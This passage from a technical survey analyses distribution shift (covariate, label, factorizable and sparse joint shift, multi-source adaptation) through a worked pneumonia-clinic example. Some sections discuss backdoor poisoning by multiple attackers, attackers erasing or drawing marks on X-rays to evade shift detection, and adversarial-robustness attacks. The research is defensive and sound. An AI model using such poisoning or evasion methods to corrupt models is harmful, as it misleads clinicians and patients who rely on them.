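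The joint KL divergence doesn't rank the shifts by how many errors they cause either. The new scanner has the smallest joint divergence of the four and causes the most errors. KL divergence doesn't depend on the rule in use, and the outbreak moves a lot of probability between cells without making the rule much worse.

The ceiling for the cancelling changes is low even though the best shared rule has changed. The divergence term is zero, and λ is only one point higher than with no shift, because the best shared rule is now "everyone is well", which is wrong for 20% of patients in training and 5% in the target. A hospital also cannot compute λ without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as a condition. If some rule works well in both domains, then a low training error and a small divergence guarantee a low target error. That guarantee is useful when the features nearly determine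 the label. With a single mark, no rule has an error below 12% in training, so λ can never be small.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version that uses the L1 distance between the features in place of d/2, and replaces λ with the average gap between the two domains' P(y=1|x), taken over whichever domain gives the smaller average. They expected this gap to be small in practice and concentrated on the features. Under the cancelling changes, the chance of illness falls by 50 points for patients with the mark and by 3.9 points for the rest, an average of 15 points. The ceiling is then 12 + 0 + 15 = 27%, much closer to the actual 21%.

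### Inputs that never occurred in training, and noisy labels

Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the average gap in P(y|x), a natural measure of concept shift, has no definite value when the target contains inputs that never occur in training, because P(y|x) could be anything at an input with probability zero. The points along a line are an extreme case, since the training points are odd-numbered and labelled 0, while the target points are even-numbered and labelled 1. The training distribution doesn't determine the labels of even-numbered points, so the statement that P(y|x) stayed the same was only one permissible reading.

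Chen and Xia avoid this problem with optimal transport, which looks for the plan that turns the training distribution into the target distribution with the least movement. This plan pairs most training inputs with nearby target inputs. Chen and Xia define covariate shift as the average distance between paired inputs, plus a small penalty that makes the best plan unique. They define concept shift as the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs.

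On the line of points, the earth needs to move only one step, so the covariate shift can be tiny. The concept shift is 1, its largest possible value, because all the earth moves from a point labelled 0 to a point labelled 1. This seems to describe why a learner fails there better than "the features changed and P(y|x) did not". For the cancelling changes in the clinic, all the earth stays where it is (ignoring the small penalty), and the concept shift is 0.15, the same as the average gap.

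The resulting bound has the form

target error ≤ training-domain error + A × covariate shift + B × concept shift

Here B measures how sharply the loss can change with the label, and A measures how sharply it can change with the input, through the model's output. The bound has no λ and covers numerical predictions and any number of classes. It also allows noisy labels, where patients with identical images have different diagnoses. Chen and Xia criticise existing theory for assuming that the input determines the label, although Ben-David and colleagues did allow probabilistic labels.

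The two shifts are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution look far apart. This spurious distance shrinks very slowly as the samples grow. At the rate that Chen and Xia quote, halving it in 70 dimensions would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much data. They correct for it by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between halves from the same domain, and subtracting the square of that distance from the squared distance between domains.

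Noisy labels can inflate the estimate of concept shift, because it uses the recorded label of each paired example in place of the label's probability. If two patients with identical images have different diagnoses by chance, the difference counts as concept shift. Chen and Xia prove that the excess is zero when the input determines the label. Otherwise, it is at most the sum of the square roots of the two domains' irreducible errors, where irreducible error is the squared error that no model could remove. They consider this small when the features predict the label well.

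In the clinic the bias is not small. With no shift, two patients with the same image have different diagnoses 18.2% of the time, so the estimate would be 0.182 even with unlimited data, although the true concept shift is zero. Under the cancelling changes the true value rises to 0.15, but the estimate would rise only to 0.196. Subtracting the no-shift figure would not help, because the bias differs between the two cases (0.182 and 0.046). The new definition therefore handles noisy labels much better than the estimator does.

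The method also needs labels from the target, and anyone who has those can measure the target error directly, so its practical use is to diagnose why a model failed. Chen and Xia apply it to a public competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their shape. Thousands of entrants had struggled to predict results for new enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 families and tested it on 120 others. The estimated bound was generally just above the actual error, and concept shift accounted for much of the bound. They conclude that concept shift caused the entrants' difficulty.

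On ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours, the bound followed the test error during training. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object, the bound rose and fell with the error but was much too high. The PACS figures measure the shift between the network's internal representations rather than between the images, so they depend on the particular trained model as well as the data.

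### One attacker's features and the pooled features

In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta and co-authors try to explain why each attacker's success rate falls when several attackers plant backdoors in one training set. Their explanation is based on salient features, the ones the model associates with a class. For the class "bird", an attacker's images might contain wings, beaks and the attacker's trigger. But the model trains on everyone's images, and the trigger is less common among all the images labelled "bird" than among the attacker's own. As more attackers join, the trigger becomes too rare to make the model predict "bird".

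The appendix expresses this as a divergence between the attacker's features for a class and the pooled features, which a defender should try to make as large as possible. However, Datta and co-authors do not specify which divergence they mean, and they report no values for it. They measured attack success and accuracy instead. The appendix mentions KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, but as possible ways to work out which contributor an incoming image most resembles. Their experiments avoided that problem by assuming that the defender already knew which contributor it was.

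In their experiments, the defender supplied 40% of the data and the attackers supplied the other 60% in equal shares. Suppose that half of each attacker's "bird" images carry that attacker's trigger, and that "bird" is equally common in everyone's data. A lone attacker's trigger is then on 30% of all "bird" images, and with five attackers each trigger is on 6%. If the trigger is the only feature that counts, the formula gives a KL divergence of an attacker's "bird" images relative to the pool of 0.087 nats with one attacker and 0.744 nats with five.

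This agrees with the explanation, but the divergence would rise by exactly as much if the four newcomers were honest. The formula cannot separate the effect of competition between attackers from the effect of each one supplying a smaller part of the data. Testing this would require replacing the other attackers with honest contributors and seeing whether the remaining attacker did better.

One of their own results also fits poorly with dilution. Under dilution, attacks should succeed more often when attackers choose different target labels, because each trigger then competes with fewer others in its class. On CIFAR-10, four attackers averaged a 48.5% success rate when all chose "bird" and 19.7% when each chose a different label. Across two image collections, with two or four attackers, success was lower with different labels in 11 of 12 comparisons. Datta and co-authors note only that success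 remained below the rate for a lone attacker.

This may be because all the triggers were patterns of randomly coloured pixels. A model could learn that such pixels in general mean "bird" when the attackers all use that label, but not when similar patterns come with four different labels. If so, the attackers' main problem would be contradictory labels for similar inputs, which a comparison of features within one class cannot detect.

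## Theory of joint shift

Divergences do not settle whether two shifts do more harm together than apart, but in the pneumonia clinic we can calculate the harm directly. Let s be the share of patients who are sick and f the share of well patients who show the mark. As long as 20% of the sick lack the mark, the error of the rule "mark means sick" is

E(s, f) = 0.2s + (1 − s)f

In training, s is 0.2 and f is 0.1, so the error is 12%.

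### The interaction term

The interaction term is the actual error minus the additive baseline (the training error plus the change from each shift alone):

E(s, f) − E(s, 0.1) − E(0.2, f) + E(0.2, 0.1)

The first two terms come to (1 − s)(f − 0.1) and the last two to −0.8(f − 0.1). Their sum is

−(s − 0.2)(f − 0.1)

When false marks become more common, the interaction is therefore negative if illness also becomes more common and positive if illness becomes rarer.

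| | Label shift alone | Domain shift alone | Additive baseline | Both shifts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and new scanner (s = 0.5, f = 0.3) | 15% | 28% | 31% | 25% | −6 points |
| Rarer illness and new scanner (s = 0.05, f = 0.3) | 10.5% | 28% | 26.5% | 29.5% | +3 points |

In the outbreak, the two shifts together raise the error less than the new scanner does alone, because the scanner's extra mistakes are all on well patients, and there are now fewer of those patients. If illness becomes rarer instead, that shift lowers the error on its own but increases the error that the new scanner adds.

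The same reasoning works for any fixed classifier and any number of labels. The error is the sum over labels of P(y) times the error rate within label y. Label shift changes only P(y), and pure domain shift changes only the error rates within labels. The interaction is the sum over labels of the change in P(y) times the change in error rate. The shifts compound when domain shift raises error rates most for the labels that are becoming more common.

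The attacker who erases the mark from half of the marked sick patients' X-rays raises the error from 12% to 20% in normal times. During the outbreak, the additive baseline is 23% but the actual error is 35%, so an attacker who can choose the timing would do best to attack then.

These results are for a hospital that keeps its old rule. If it could always switch to the best rule based on the mark, both signs would reverse. For the outbreak and the new scanner, the best rule's errors under each shift alone give a baseline of 23%, but its error when both occur is 25%. For rarer illness and the new scanner, the baseline is 13%, but the best rule is to call everyone well, which is wrong for only 5%. So anyone who claims that two shifts compound has to specify whether the model is retrained in between.

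The formula does not cover two shifts that both change the features within a label. Suppose marks always appear in both lungs, and the rule flags a patient if either lung shows one. If one attacker erases every mark in sick patients' left lungs and another erases every mark in their right lungs, neither does any harm alone, but together they make the rule miss every sick patient, and the error rises from 12% to 28%. But if the rule looks for a single mark and two attackers each erase half of the sick patients' marks, they may pick the same half, and the second attacker then does no further harm. Joint shifts do not always do more harm than their parts, so experiments have to measure the interaction case by case.

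### What a hospital can infer without target labels

Without diagnoses from the target, a hospital knows neither s nor f. In the clinic, the target table has four cells that sum to 100%, so three numbers are unknown. The images provide only one, and the other two must come from an assumption about the shift.

A shift is identifiable if only one target distribution fits both the assumption and the observed features. Pure label shift is identifiable in the clinic, but if the assumption is wrong, it can lead to a precise but incorrect estimate. When the outbreak and the new scanner arrive together, 55% of images show the mark. A hospital that assumed pure label shift would infer that 64% of patients are sick and that the rule misclassifies 16% of all patients. The true figures are 50% and 25%.

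It is convenient to describe a shift by its weights,

w(x,y) = Q(x,y) / P(x,y)

which are the factors by which each combination of features and label becomes more or less common. Under label shift the weight depends only on y, and under covariate shift only on x. Researchers have proposed several models of joint shift that allow more than this while trying to keep the problem solvable.

### Generalized label shift

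Sometimes the raw features change completely while something more abstract stays the same. The handwritten digits in two collections may differ in every pixel, although the outlines of the sevens look alike. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, therefore assume label shift in a representation z = g(x), a summary that the model computes from the input:

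Q(z|y) = P(z|y) for every label y

In the clinic, the mark would not work as z, because the new scanner adds marks to images of healthy patients. Fluid around the lung might work if both scanners show it equally well.

The assumption is very weak by itself, because a representation that turns every image into the same number satisfies it but is useless for diagnosis. A guarantee of accuracy must therefore also depend on how well the model does in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that under generalized label shift, the training-domain and target errors add up to at most twice the largest error rate within any one label in training. For the outbreak alone, that largest rate is 20% (the sick patients without a mark), so the two errors sum to at most 40%. Subtracting the 12% training error leaves at most 28% for the target, where the actual error is 15%. The bound of Ben-David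 and colleagues gives 60%.

They also bound the change in error when the assumption fails. The bound is the sum of two terms, one for the change in label shares and one for the largest change in how often the model confuses one label with another. For the outbreak with the new scanner, the terms are 12 and 40 points, so the bound is 52 points, while the actual change is 13. The sum is only an upper limit, so it isn't evidence that the losses themselves add.

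A common remedy for domain shift can make predictions worse when label shares also change. In domain-adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict which domain an example came from, and the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. If this worked perfectly, the model would predict "sick" equally often in both domains. But 20% of patients are sick in training and 50% in the outbreak, so its error rates in the two domains would add up to at least 30 percentage points. The old rule's error rates, without adaptation, add up to 27. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for any number of classes, extending a result by Zhao and colleagues for two.

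They suggest estimating the new label shares and reweighting the training examples before aligning the domains. This improved three existing algorithms, most when the label shares differed greatly. But the estimate relies on generalized label shift, and a good match after reweighting does not show that this assumption holds. In the clinic with the outbreak and the new scanner, reweighting the training data to 64% sick reproduces the observed 55% of marks exactly, even though the mark violates the assumption.

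### Factorizable joint shift

He, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, propose that the weights split into a factor for the features and a factor for the label:

w(x,y) = u(x)v(y)

Covariate shift is the case with v(y) = 1, and label shift is the case with u(x) = 1. He and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts people's health from their wealth. The model learns from hospital patients, who are sicker and richer than the population it is meant for. He and colleagues describe the two biases as statistically independent. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, objects that the condition has little to do with statistical independence and compares it to the separation of variables in differential equations.

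In the clinic, the condition means that the odds of illness change by the same factor for every image. In training the odds are 2 to 1 with a mark and 1 to 18 without one, so a mark multiplies the odds by 36. During the outbreak the odds are 8 to 1 with a mark and 2 to 9 without one, so a mark still multiplies them by 36. With the new scanner, a mark is weaker evidence of illness and multiplies the odds by only 9.3. The outbreak combined with the new scanner is therefore a joint shift that is not factorizable.

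In his 2026 paper, Tasche shows which joint shifts are factorizable, generalising an observation that he credits to Dong and colleagues. The argument has two steps:

1. Multiply the training probability of each patient by v(y), and rescale so that the total is 1. This changes the label shares but not the features within each label, so it is a label shift.
2. Multiply the result by u(x) and rescale again. All patients with the same image are affected equally, so P(y|x) stays as it was after the first step. This is a covariate shift.

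The final weights are proportional to u(x)v(y), so every factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. It is also a covariate shift followed by a label shift. Conversely, any sequence of label and covariate shifts gives a factorizable joint shift, because the product of their weights is still a function of x times a function of y.

This also shows why unlabelled data are not enough to identify the shift. After any label shift, a covariate shift can bring the images to the observed proportions. The next table gives three such sequences, each ending with the mark on 45% of images.

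| Share of sick after the label shift | Images with the mark at that point | Covariate shift that follows | Final share of sick | Final error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | None | 50% | 15% |
| 20% (no label shift) | 24% | Marked images rise to 45% | 33% | 17.9% |
| 10% | 17% | Marked images rise to 45% | 22.5% | 25.1% |

Other choices for the label shift give errors from about 14.2% to just under 55%. This range is narrower than the 0% to 100% possible with no assumption, but still too wide to be very useful. Factorizable joint shift includes both label shift and covariate shift as explanations, so assuming it does not determine which of the two is correct.

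He and colleagues train two networks to estimate u and v. They point out that without target labels the training can collapse to v(y) = 1, which is covariate shift, so they allow u only a limited number of values. They tested the method on artificial data based on the wealth example and measured how badly the predicted probabilities fitted the target. The method scored 0.626, compared with 0.765 for a model with no adaptation and 0.600 for one trained on labelled target data. But the true u had only two values, one for the rich and one for the poor, so the restriction suited the test unusually well. Tasche advises caution in using the method.

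He himself narrows the possibilities by requiring that the covariate shift leave the label shares unchanged. The factor v(y) is then exactly the ratio of the new label share to the old one. With only one mark, this requirement rules out everything except pure label shift. Richer features also allow a covariate shift, but that shift does not change the chance of illness for a given image, so predictions for individual patients are the same with or without it, provided the label shares are the same.

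To estimate the shares, Tasche generalises the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The hospital starts with a guess at the share of sick patients, calculates each target patient's chance of illness under that guess, and takes the average as its next guess. If 45% of images show the mark, a starting guess of 20% leads to 32.9%, 41.3%, 45.6% and eventually 50%. (The value after one step, 32.9%, is the answer under covariate shift.)

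The algorithm can fail to identify a single label distribution when the label is a number rather than a category. In one of Tasche's examples, the label can be any number and the feature has only two values. Three different starting guesses led to conspicuously different label distributions, all of which reproduced the target's feature shares almost perfectly. He found no obvious criterion for preferring one, although the training distribution is a natural starting guess.

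Generalized label shift implies factorizable joint shift if, in both domains, the representation keeps all the information that the input carries about the label. Tasche suggests that one might then skip the search for a representation and run the EM algorithm on the original features. Tasche and colleagues prove the reverse implication for tasks in which the input determines the label, which is far from true of diagnosis from a single mark.

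### Sparse joint shift

A different restriction is that only a few features shift together with the label. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Over two years, departures rise in some states and fall in others, but among customers in the same state who make the same choice, the other features stay much the same.

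Formally, let I be a set of at most m of the d features. Under sparse joint shift, the other features keep their distribution once the label and the features in I are given:

Q(x_other | x_I, y) = P(x_other | x_I, y)

Equivalently, the weight w(x,y) depends only on the label and the features in I. It can be any function of them, so the relationship between state and departures may change in ways that are not possible under factorizable joint shift. Label shift is the case where I is empty.

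The company doesn't know which features have shifted, so it has to compare rival explanations, each with its own set of features that may have shifted. It can compare two explanations using only the features outside both sets. Chen and colleagues prove that the shift is identifiable if those features have linearly independent distributions across the labels, for every rival set and every value of the shifted features. With two labels, the features must be distributed differently under each label. With more, no label's distribution may be a weighted combination of the others'. If more than half of the features may shift, two rival sets can cover all of them, leaving none for the comparison.

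Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, searches for weights that depend on only a few features and make the reweighted training features match the target's. It then applies the weights to labelled training examples to estimate the model's accuracy in the target. It also outputs which features the weights depend on. They report that SEES reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% on data sets with natural shifts. The assumption is more plausible for a table of customer records than for the pixels of an X-ray, nearly all of which may change with a new scanner.

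### The conditional probability shift model

Sometimes a person can say in advance which features matter. In *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), Teisseyre and Mielniczuk separate chosen features z, such as age, from the remaining features x. They assume that P(x|y,z) stays fixed while P(y|z) changes. They can ignore a change in the age mix alone, because it does not change the chance of illness for a patient of known age and symptoms.

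In their example, half of the patients are over 40. Illness rises from 40% to 50% among the older patients and falls from 20% to 10% among the younger ones. The overall share stays at 30%, so a method that checks only this share detects no change. If we add the clinic's mark to the example, it appears on 31% of all images before and after the shift, but it rises from 38% to 45% among older patients and falls from 24% to 17% among younger ones. Solving the label-shift equation separately for each age group recovers the new illness rates of 50% and 10%.

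The corrected prediction is

Q(y|x,z) ∝ P(y|x,z) × Q(y|z) / P(y|z)

where the results for all labels are then rescaled to sum to 1. A younger patient with a mark previously had a two-in-three chance of being ill. The odds of 2 to 1 are now multiplied by (0.1/0.9)/(0.2/0.8), or 0.44, and the chance falls to 47%. The best diagnosis changes from sick to well, although neither the overall share of sick patients nor the overall share of marks has changed.

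When z has many values, separate equations for each group would be unreliable. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk instead fit a logistic regression for Q(y|z), using an EM algorithm because the target labels are missing. They tested the method on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients, resampled to create the shift. In one case, 5% of patients in both age groups had chronic lung disease in training, and the share among patients over 60 rose to 75% in the target. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each label, was 50.8% without correction, 62.6% with an EM method for ordinary label shift, 60.8% with SEES and 79.6% with the new method. When 20% of patients had the disease in training, SEES usually did better.

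The resampling made the assumption true, and the method was given age as the relevant feature z. A hospital would have to choose z itself. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk list two open problems, which are how to choose z from data and how well the method works when the assumption is slightly violated.

### Several labelled training domains

Hospitals often have labelled data from more than one place. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers m training domains with different label proportions. Most of them have the same distribution of features within each label as the target, but a fraction ε may contain arbitrary data.

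Differences in label shares between hospitals are not a problem, because the labels let each hospital separate images of sick patients from those of healthy patients. One hospital with good data is enough for identification if the features of the labels are linearly independent. Additional hospitals improve precision and make it possible to notice that some of the data are bad.

For each domain, Xu and colleagues measure how well a proposed set of label shares reproduces the target's features. They compare this with the fit of a rough first estimate. Sound domains tend to agree on how much the fit changes, so domains that disagree are easier to find and discard. If each domain has n labelled examples, there are N unlabelled target examples and K labels, the error in the estimated shares is at most of the order of

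√(ε/n) + √(K/(mn)) + √(K/N)

apart from logarithmic factors. With one sound domain it is √(K/n) + √(K/N). Quadrupling the number of domains halves the middle term but does nothing to the first one, which comes from the bad domains. If their fraction stays the same, reducing that term requires more examples per domain.

In simulations with 40 domains of 100 examples each, Xu and colleagues corrupted some domains by flipping half of the labels in the larger class. Even when 40% of the domains were corrupted, their method performed nearly as well as one given the list of uncorrupted domains. The choice of domains also seems to matter with real satellite images. Averaging over all domains estimated the label shares better than using a single domain, but the resulting classifiers had a higher error rate, 34.9% compared with 31.0%.

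### Shifts that an attacker would choose

All of these models except generalized label shift describe a target with the same kinds of patient as in training, only in different proportions. An attacker can cause such a shift by choosing which patients the model sees, but usually not by editing images.

| Assumption | Attacker who edits test images | Attacker who chooses which patients the model sees |
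|---|---|---|
| Generalized label shift | Respects it if the representation ignores the edit | Respects it if the choice depends only on the label |
| Factorizable joint shift | Usually violates it | Respects it if the chance of selection is a factor for the image times a factor for the label |
| Sparse joint shift | Usually violates it | Respects it if the choice depends only on the label and a few features |
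| Conditional probability shift | Usually violates it | Respects it if the choice depends only on the label and z |
| Label shift with several training domains | Violates it | Respects it if the choice depends only on the label |

Erasing half of the sick patients' marks violates factorizable joint shift, because a mark then multiplies the odds of illness by 6 instead of 36. It also violates sparse joint shift with the mark as the only shifted feature, even though the attacker changes no other feature. That assumption requires the share with a fever among sick patients without a mark to stay fixed. Suppose that 90% of sick patients with a mark have a fever, compared with 50% of those without one. After the attack, many sick patients without a visible mark are ones whose mark the attacker erased, and they still have their fevers, so the share rises from 50% to 77%.

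An attacker also has a reason to violate these assumptions. Suppose the attacker erases half of the sick patients' marks and draws marks on an equal number of well patients' X-rays. The mark still appears on 24% of images, so the change can't be detected from the images alone, just as with rarer illness and a faulty scanner. But the error rises from 12% to 28%.

Backdoors also cause a problem for weighting methods. In the white-square attack, the target contains X-rays that have the square and whose correct label is "sick", a combination that never occurred in training. Computing its weight would require dividing by zero, and Tasche's framework assumes such cases do not occur. A representation that ignored the square could still satisfy generalized label shift, but the backdoor works only if the model has learned to use the square.

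Of these models, only the one by Xu and colleagues allows for malicious training data from the start. Its bad domains can contain anything, so it makes no difference whether one attacker controls them all or each has a different attacker. But the method needs an upper limit on the fraction of bad domains, and the target must obey label shift. It also relies on the good domains outweighing the bad ones. In some experiments by Datta and co-authors, one defender shares a training set with two attackers. If each contributor counts as a domain, two thirds of the domains are bad, far above the 40% in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

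## Tests that separate sources of shift from variations within a source

Xu and colleagues can treat each contributor of training data as a separate domain because they know where every example came from. Target data usually arrive mixed, and what should count as one source is less obvious. For example, an attacker who edits images with two programs, each at two strengths, could count as one, two or four sources.

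### A mixture with two levels

Let Qᵢ be the distribution of examples from source i, and let Qᵢⱼ be the distribution that this source produces in its variation j, such as one attack strength. The target is a mixture over sources, and each source is a mixture over its variations:

Q(x,y) = Σᵢ πᵢ Qᵢ(x,y)

Qᵢ(x,y) = Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ(x,y)

Here πᵢ is the share of target examples that come from source i, and ρᵢⱼ is the share of those examples that have variation j. The upper level resembles the assumption that the target is approximately a mixture of several training domains, which *Multi-source Domain Adaptation in the Deep Learning Era* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) credits to Mansour and colleagues (2009).

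A fixed model's error rate averages in the same way. Suppose the pneumonia program serves two hospitals. Hospital A sends 60% of the patients, and the program errs on 12% of them. Hospital B sends the other 40% and uses two scanners equally often. The program's error rate is 12% with one scanner and 28% with the other, which averages to 20% for hospital B. The overall error rate is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 20% = 15.2%.

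Mixing alone therefore never raises the error above that of the worst component, which is 28% here. The error can exceed that only if several changes affect the same example, or if an attacker chooses the variation for each example according to how the model responds. If an attacker edits an X-ray from the new scanner, that X-ray needs its own component, because the errors for the two separate changes do not determine its error.

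Training on a mixture is less predictable, because the components can interfere with each other. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a digit recogniser reached 71.3% accuracy when adapted from the best single training domain, but 70.8% when adapted from all the training domains pooled. For labelling the parts of street scenes, pooling lowered the score from 38.7% to 37.3%. These losses are small, but one would expect the extra data to help.

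### Can a classifier tell the attacks apart?

Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell two domains apart. The same method can test whether two sets of examples come from different distributions, because the classifier can beat chance only if they do. If the distributions are the same, a model will do equally well on both sets, apart from luck. With equal numbers of examples from each set, the classifier's best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions.

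*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to attacks that alter images at test time. Such attacks usually have a limit on the size of the change, which is commonly measured with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel value. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so a limit on it permits large changes to a few pixels. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and lies between the other two.

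Their test had nine entries:

- projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps that each increase the model's loss, under each of the three norms
- two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and a bundle of attacks called AutoAttack
- stronger tunings of ℓ∞ PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

A vision transformer, a type of image classifier, correctly identified which of the nine attacks had altered a CIFAR-10 image 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. All the images showed airplanes, so the test compared features within a single label. The classifier's input was only the perturbation (the altered image minus the original), rescaled for each image. A defender doesn't have the original, so the 45.1% doesn't estimate how often a defender could recognise an attack. On the other hand, Ibrahim and colleagues trained only the transformer's last layer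 and did not try to improve it further.

An attack counted as distinct if the classifier gave the correct answer more often than any other. Seven of the nine passed. The classifier mistook the weaker Carlini–Wagner attack for its stronger tuning or for AutoAttack, because the attack program stopped early when its search got stuck and left some images almost unchanged. It also mistook the stronger DeepFool attack for ℓ∞ PGD. These two attacks have the same size limit, and the attacked model had almost the same accuracy against both (46.3% and 47.3%). A second classifier trained on just this pair was right 63% of the time on average, which suggests a total variation of at least 0.26 but also considerable overlap.

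These confusions do not match the boundary between sources and variations. The classifier could distinguish two tunings of ℓ∞ PGD that differ only in the size limit and the number of steps, but it could not distinguish DeepFool from PGD, which are different algorithms. So the test shows whether two datasets differ, but not whether they have different causes. Deciding whether two distinguishable datasets come from separate sources or are variations of one source still requires knowledge of how the data arose.

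The test can also miss a difference if the classifier is given only the features. For example, if an illness becomes rarer but a faulty scanner makes some healthy patients' images look like those of ill patients, the two changes can cancel out, leaving the overall distribution of images the same.

### Training across attacks

Ibrahim and colleagues then used adversarial training against several attacks at once. They treated each attack as a domain and added a penalty called risk extrapolation (REx):

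loss = average loss over the attacks + β × variance of the loss across the attacks

The variance term, weighted by β, penalizes a model that does well against easy attacks but fails against a hard one. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three networks. One was trained on ℓ∞ PGD alone, and the other two were trained on unaltered images, ℓ∞ PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, one with the variance term and one without it.

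| Test images | ℓ∞ PGD only | Several attacks | Several attacks with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Stronger ℓ∞ PGD | 28.9% | 16.9% | 28.2% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 44.8% | 33.5% | 43.1% |
| Worst of the norm-based attacks for each image | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% |
| Colour changes | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% |
| Spatial distortions | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% |

Training with the penalty worked much better than averaging the losses. But the network trained on ℓ∞ PGD alone was slightly more robust than the penalty-trained network to AutoAttack and to stronger PGD, which is an unseen variation of a familiar attack. The penalty-trained network did better against colour changes and spatial distortions, which are unlike anything in the training data.

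On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst attack for each image from 3.4% to 25.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.0% to 90.0%. The 3.4% and 25.9% figures exclude attack tunings so strong that nearly every model failed. For example, with the strongest Carlini–Wagner tuning on CIFAR-10, even the penalised network classified only 5.3% of images correctly.

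### Average and worst-case scores

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines two scores for a model that faces several attacks. The first is the model's average error across the attacks. The second is its error against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each image. Later papers often report the second score as union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

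Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 unaltered images. Attack A raises this to 30 and attack B raises it to 25. The average is 27.5 mistakes, and the additive baseline is 10 + 20 + 15 = 45. An attacker who can choose between A and B for each image causes 30 mistakes if every image misclassified under B is also misclassified under A, and 45 if A and B cause new mistakes on entirely different images. So for a fixed model, a choice of attacks can never cause more mistakes than the additive baseline, but it can cause many more than the worst single attack. In the MNIST experiment with the penalty, the worst single attack left 42.1% of the digits correct, and choosing the worst attack for each digit left 25.9%.

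In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The types correspond to sources of shift and the strengths to variations within a source. For each attack, they divided a model's accuracy by the best accuracy they could obtain against that attack, so that models weren't penalised for attacks that were hard for every model. They found progress on average, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can steer a model towards wrong answers but can't influence a random guess.

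They also measured how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength. If a model trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50, its accuracy should not drop sharply at 0.51. This tests variations within a source, so a model could pass and still fail against an unfamiliar type of attack.

Testing under one norm can make a model look safer than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that for ten defended models, accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

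### Why defences can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that resisting one attack can rule out resisting another. In their example, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and one feature matches the label most of the time. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other. The sum of these weak features is informative about the label, though each one alone is nearly useless.

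To put numbers on this, let the strong feature match the label 95% of the time, and let there be 10,000 faint features with centres at ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes that total 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. The errors of two simple rules are then:

| Rule | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
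|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Use the sum of the faint features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% |

No classifier can resist both attacks. If the label is +1, the ℓ∞ attacker can lower every faint feature by 0.04, which gives these features the distribution they have under −1, and leave the strong feature unchanged. If the label is −1, the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature and leave the faint ones unchanged. Both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, but the correct labels are opposite. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%.

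If the defender can choose a new rule for each situation, the joint shift here raises the error far more than the separate shifts combined. One rule keeps the error at 5% under the ℓ∞ attack and another keeps it at 2.4% under the ℓ1 attack, so the additive baseline for the best rules is below 8%. When both attacks are possible, even the best rule has an error of at least 50%. This does not contradict the limit for a fixed model, because a fixed model already has a high error against one of the two attacks.

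The measured conflict is milder on real images, which are not built like this. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that training against several attacks usually added 5–10% to the error, compared with a model trained against each attack individually. The worst case was MNIST with all three norms, where accuracy was only about 50%. Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are not useful for constructing attacks. Such a model appears to resist gradient-based attacks but fails against attacks that do not use gradients.

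They also considered an attacker who divides the permitted change between two types of attack. Against a linear classifier, splitting the change between two norms is no more effective than choosing the better norm for each input. Combining ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation, however, does more harm than choosing between them. Experiments with neural networks gave similar results, so a model that resists each attack separately may still fail when an attacker combines them.

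### Attempts to resist several attacks

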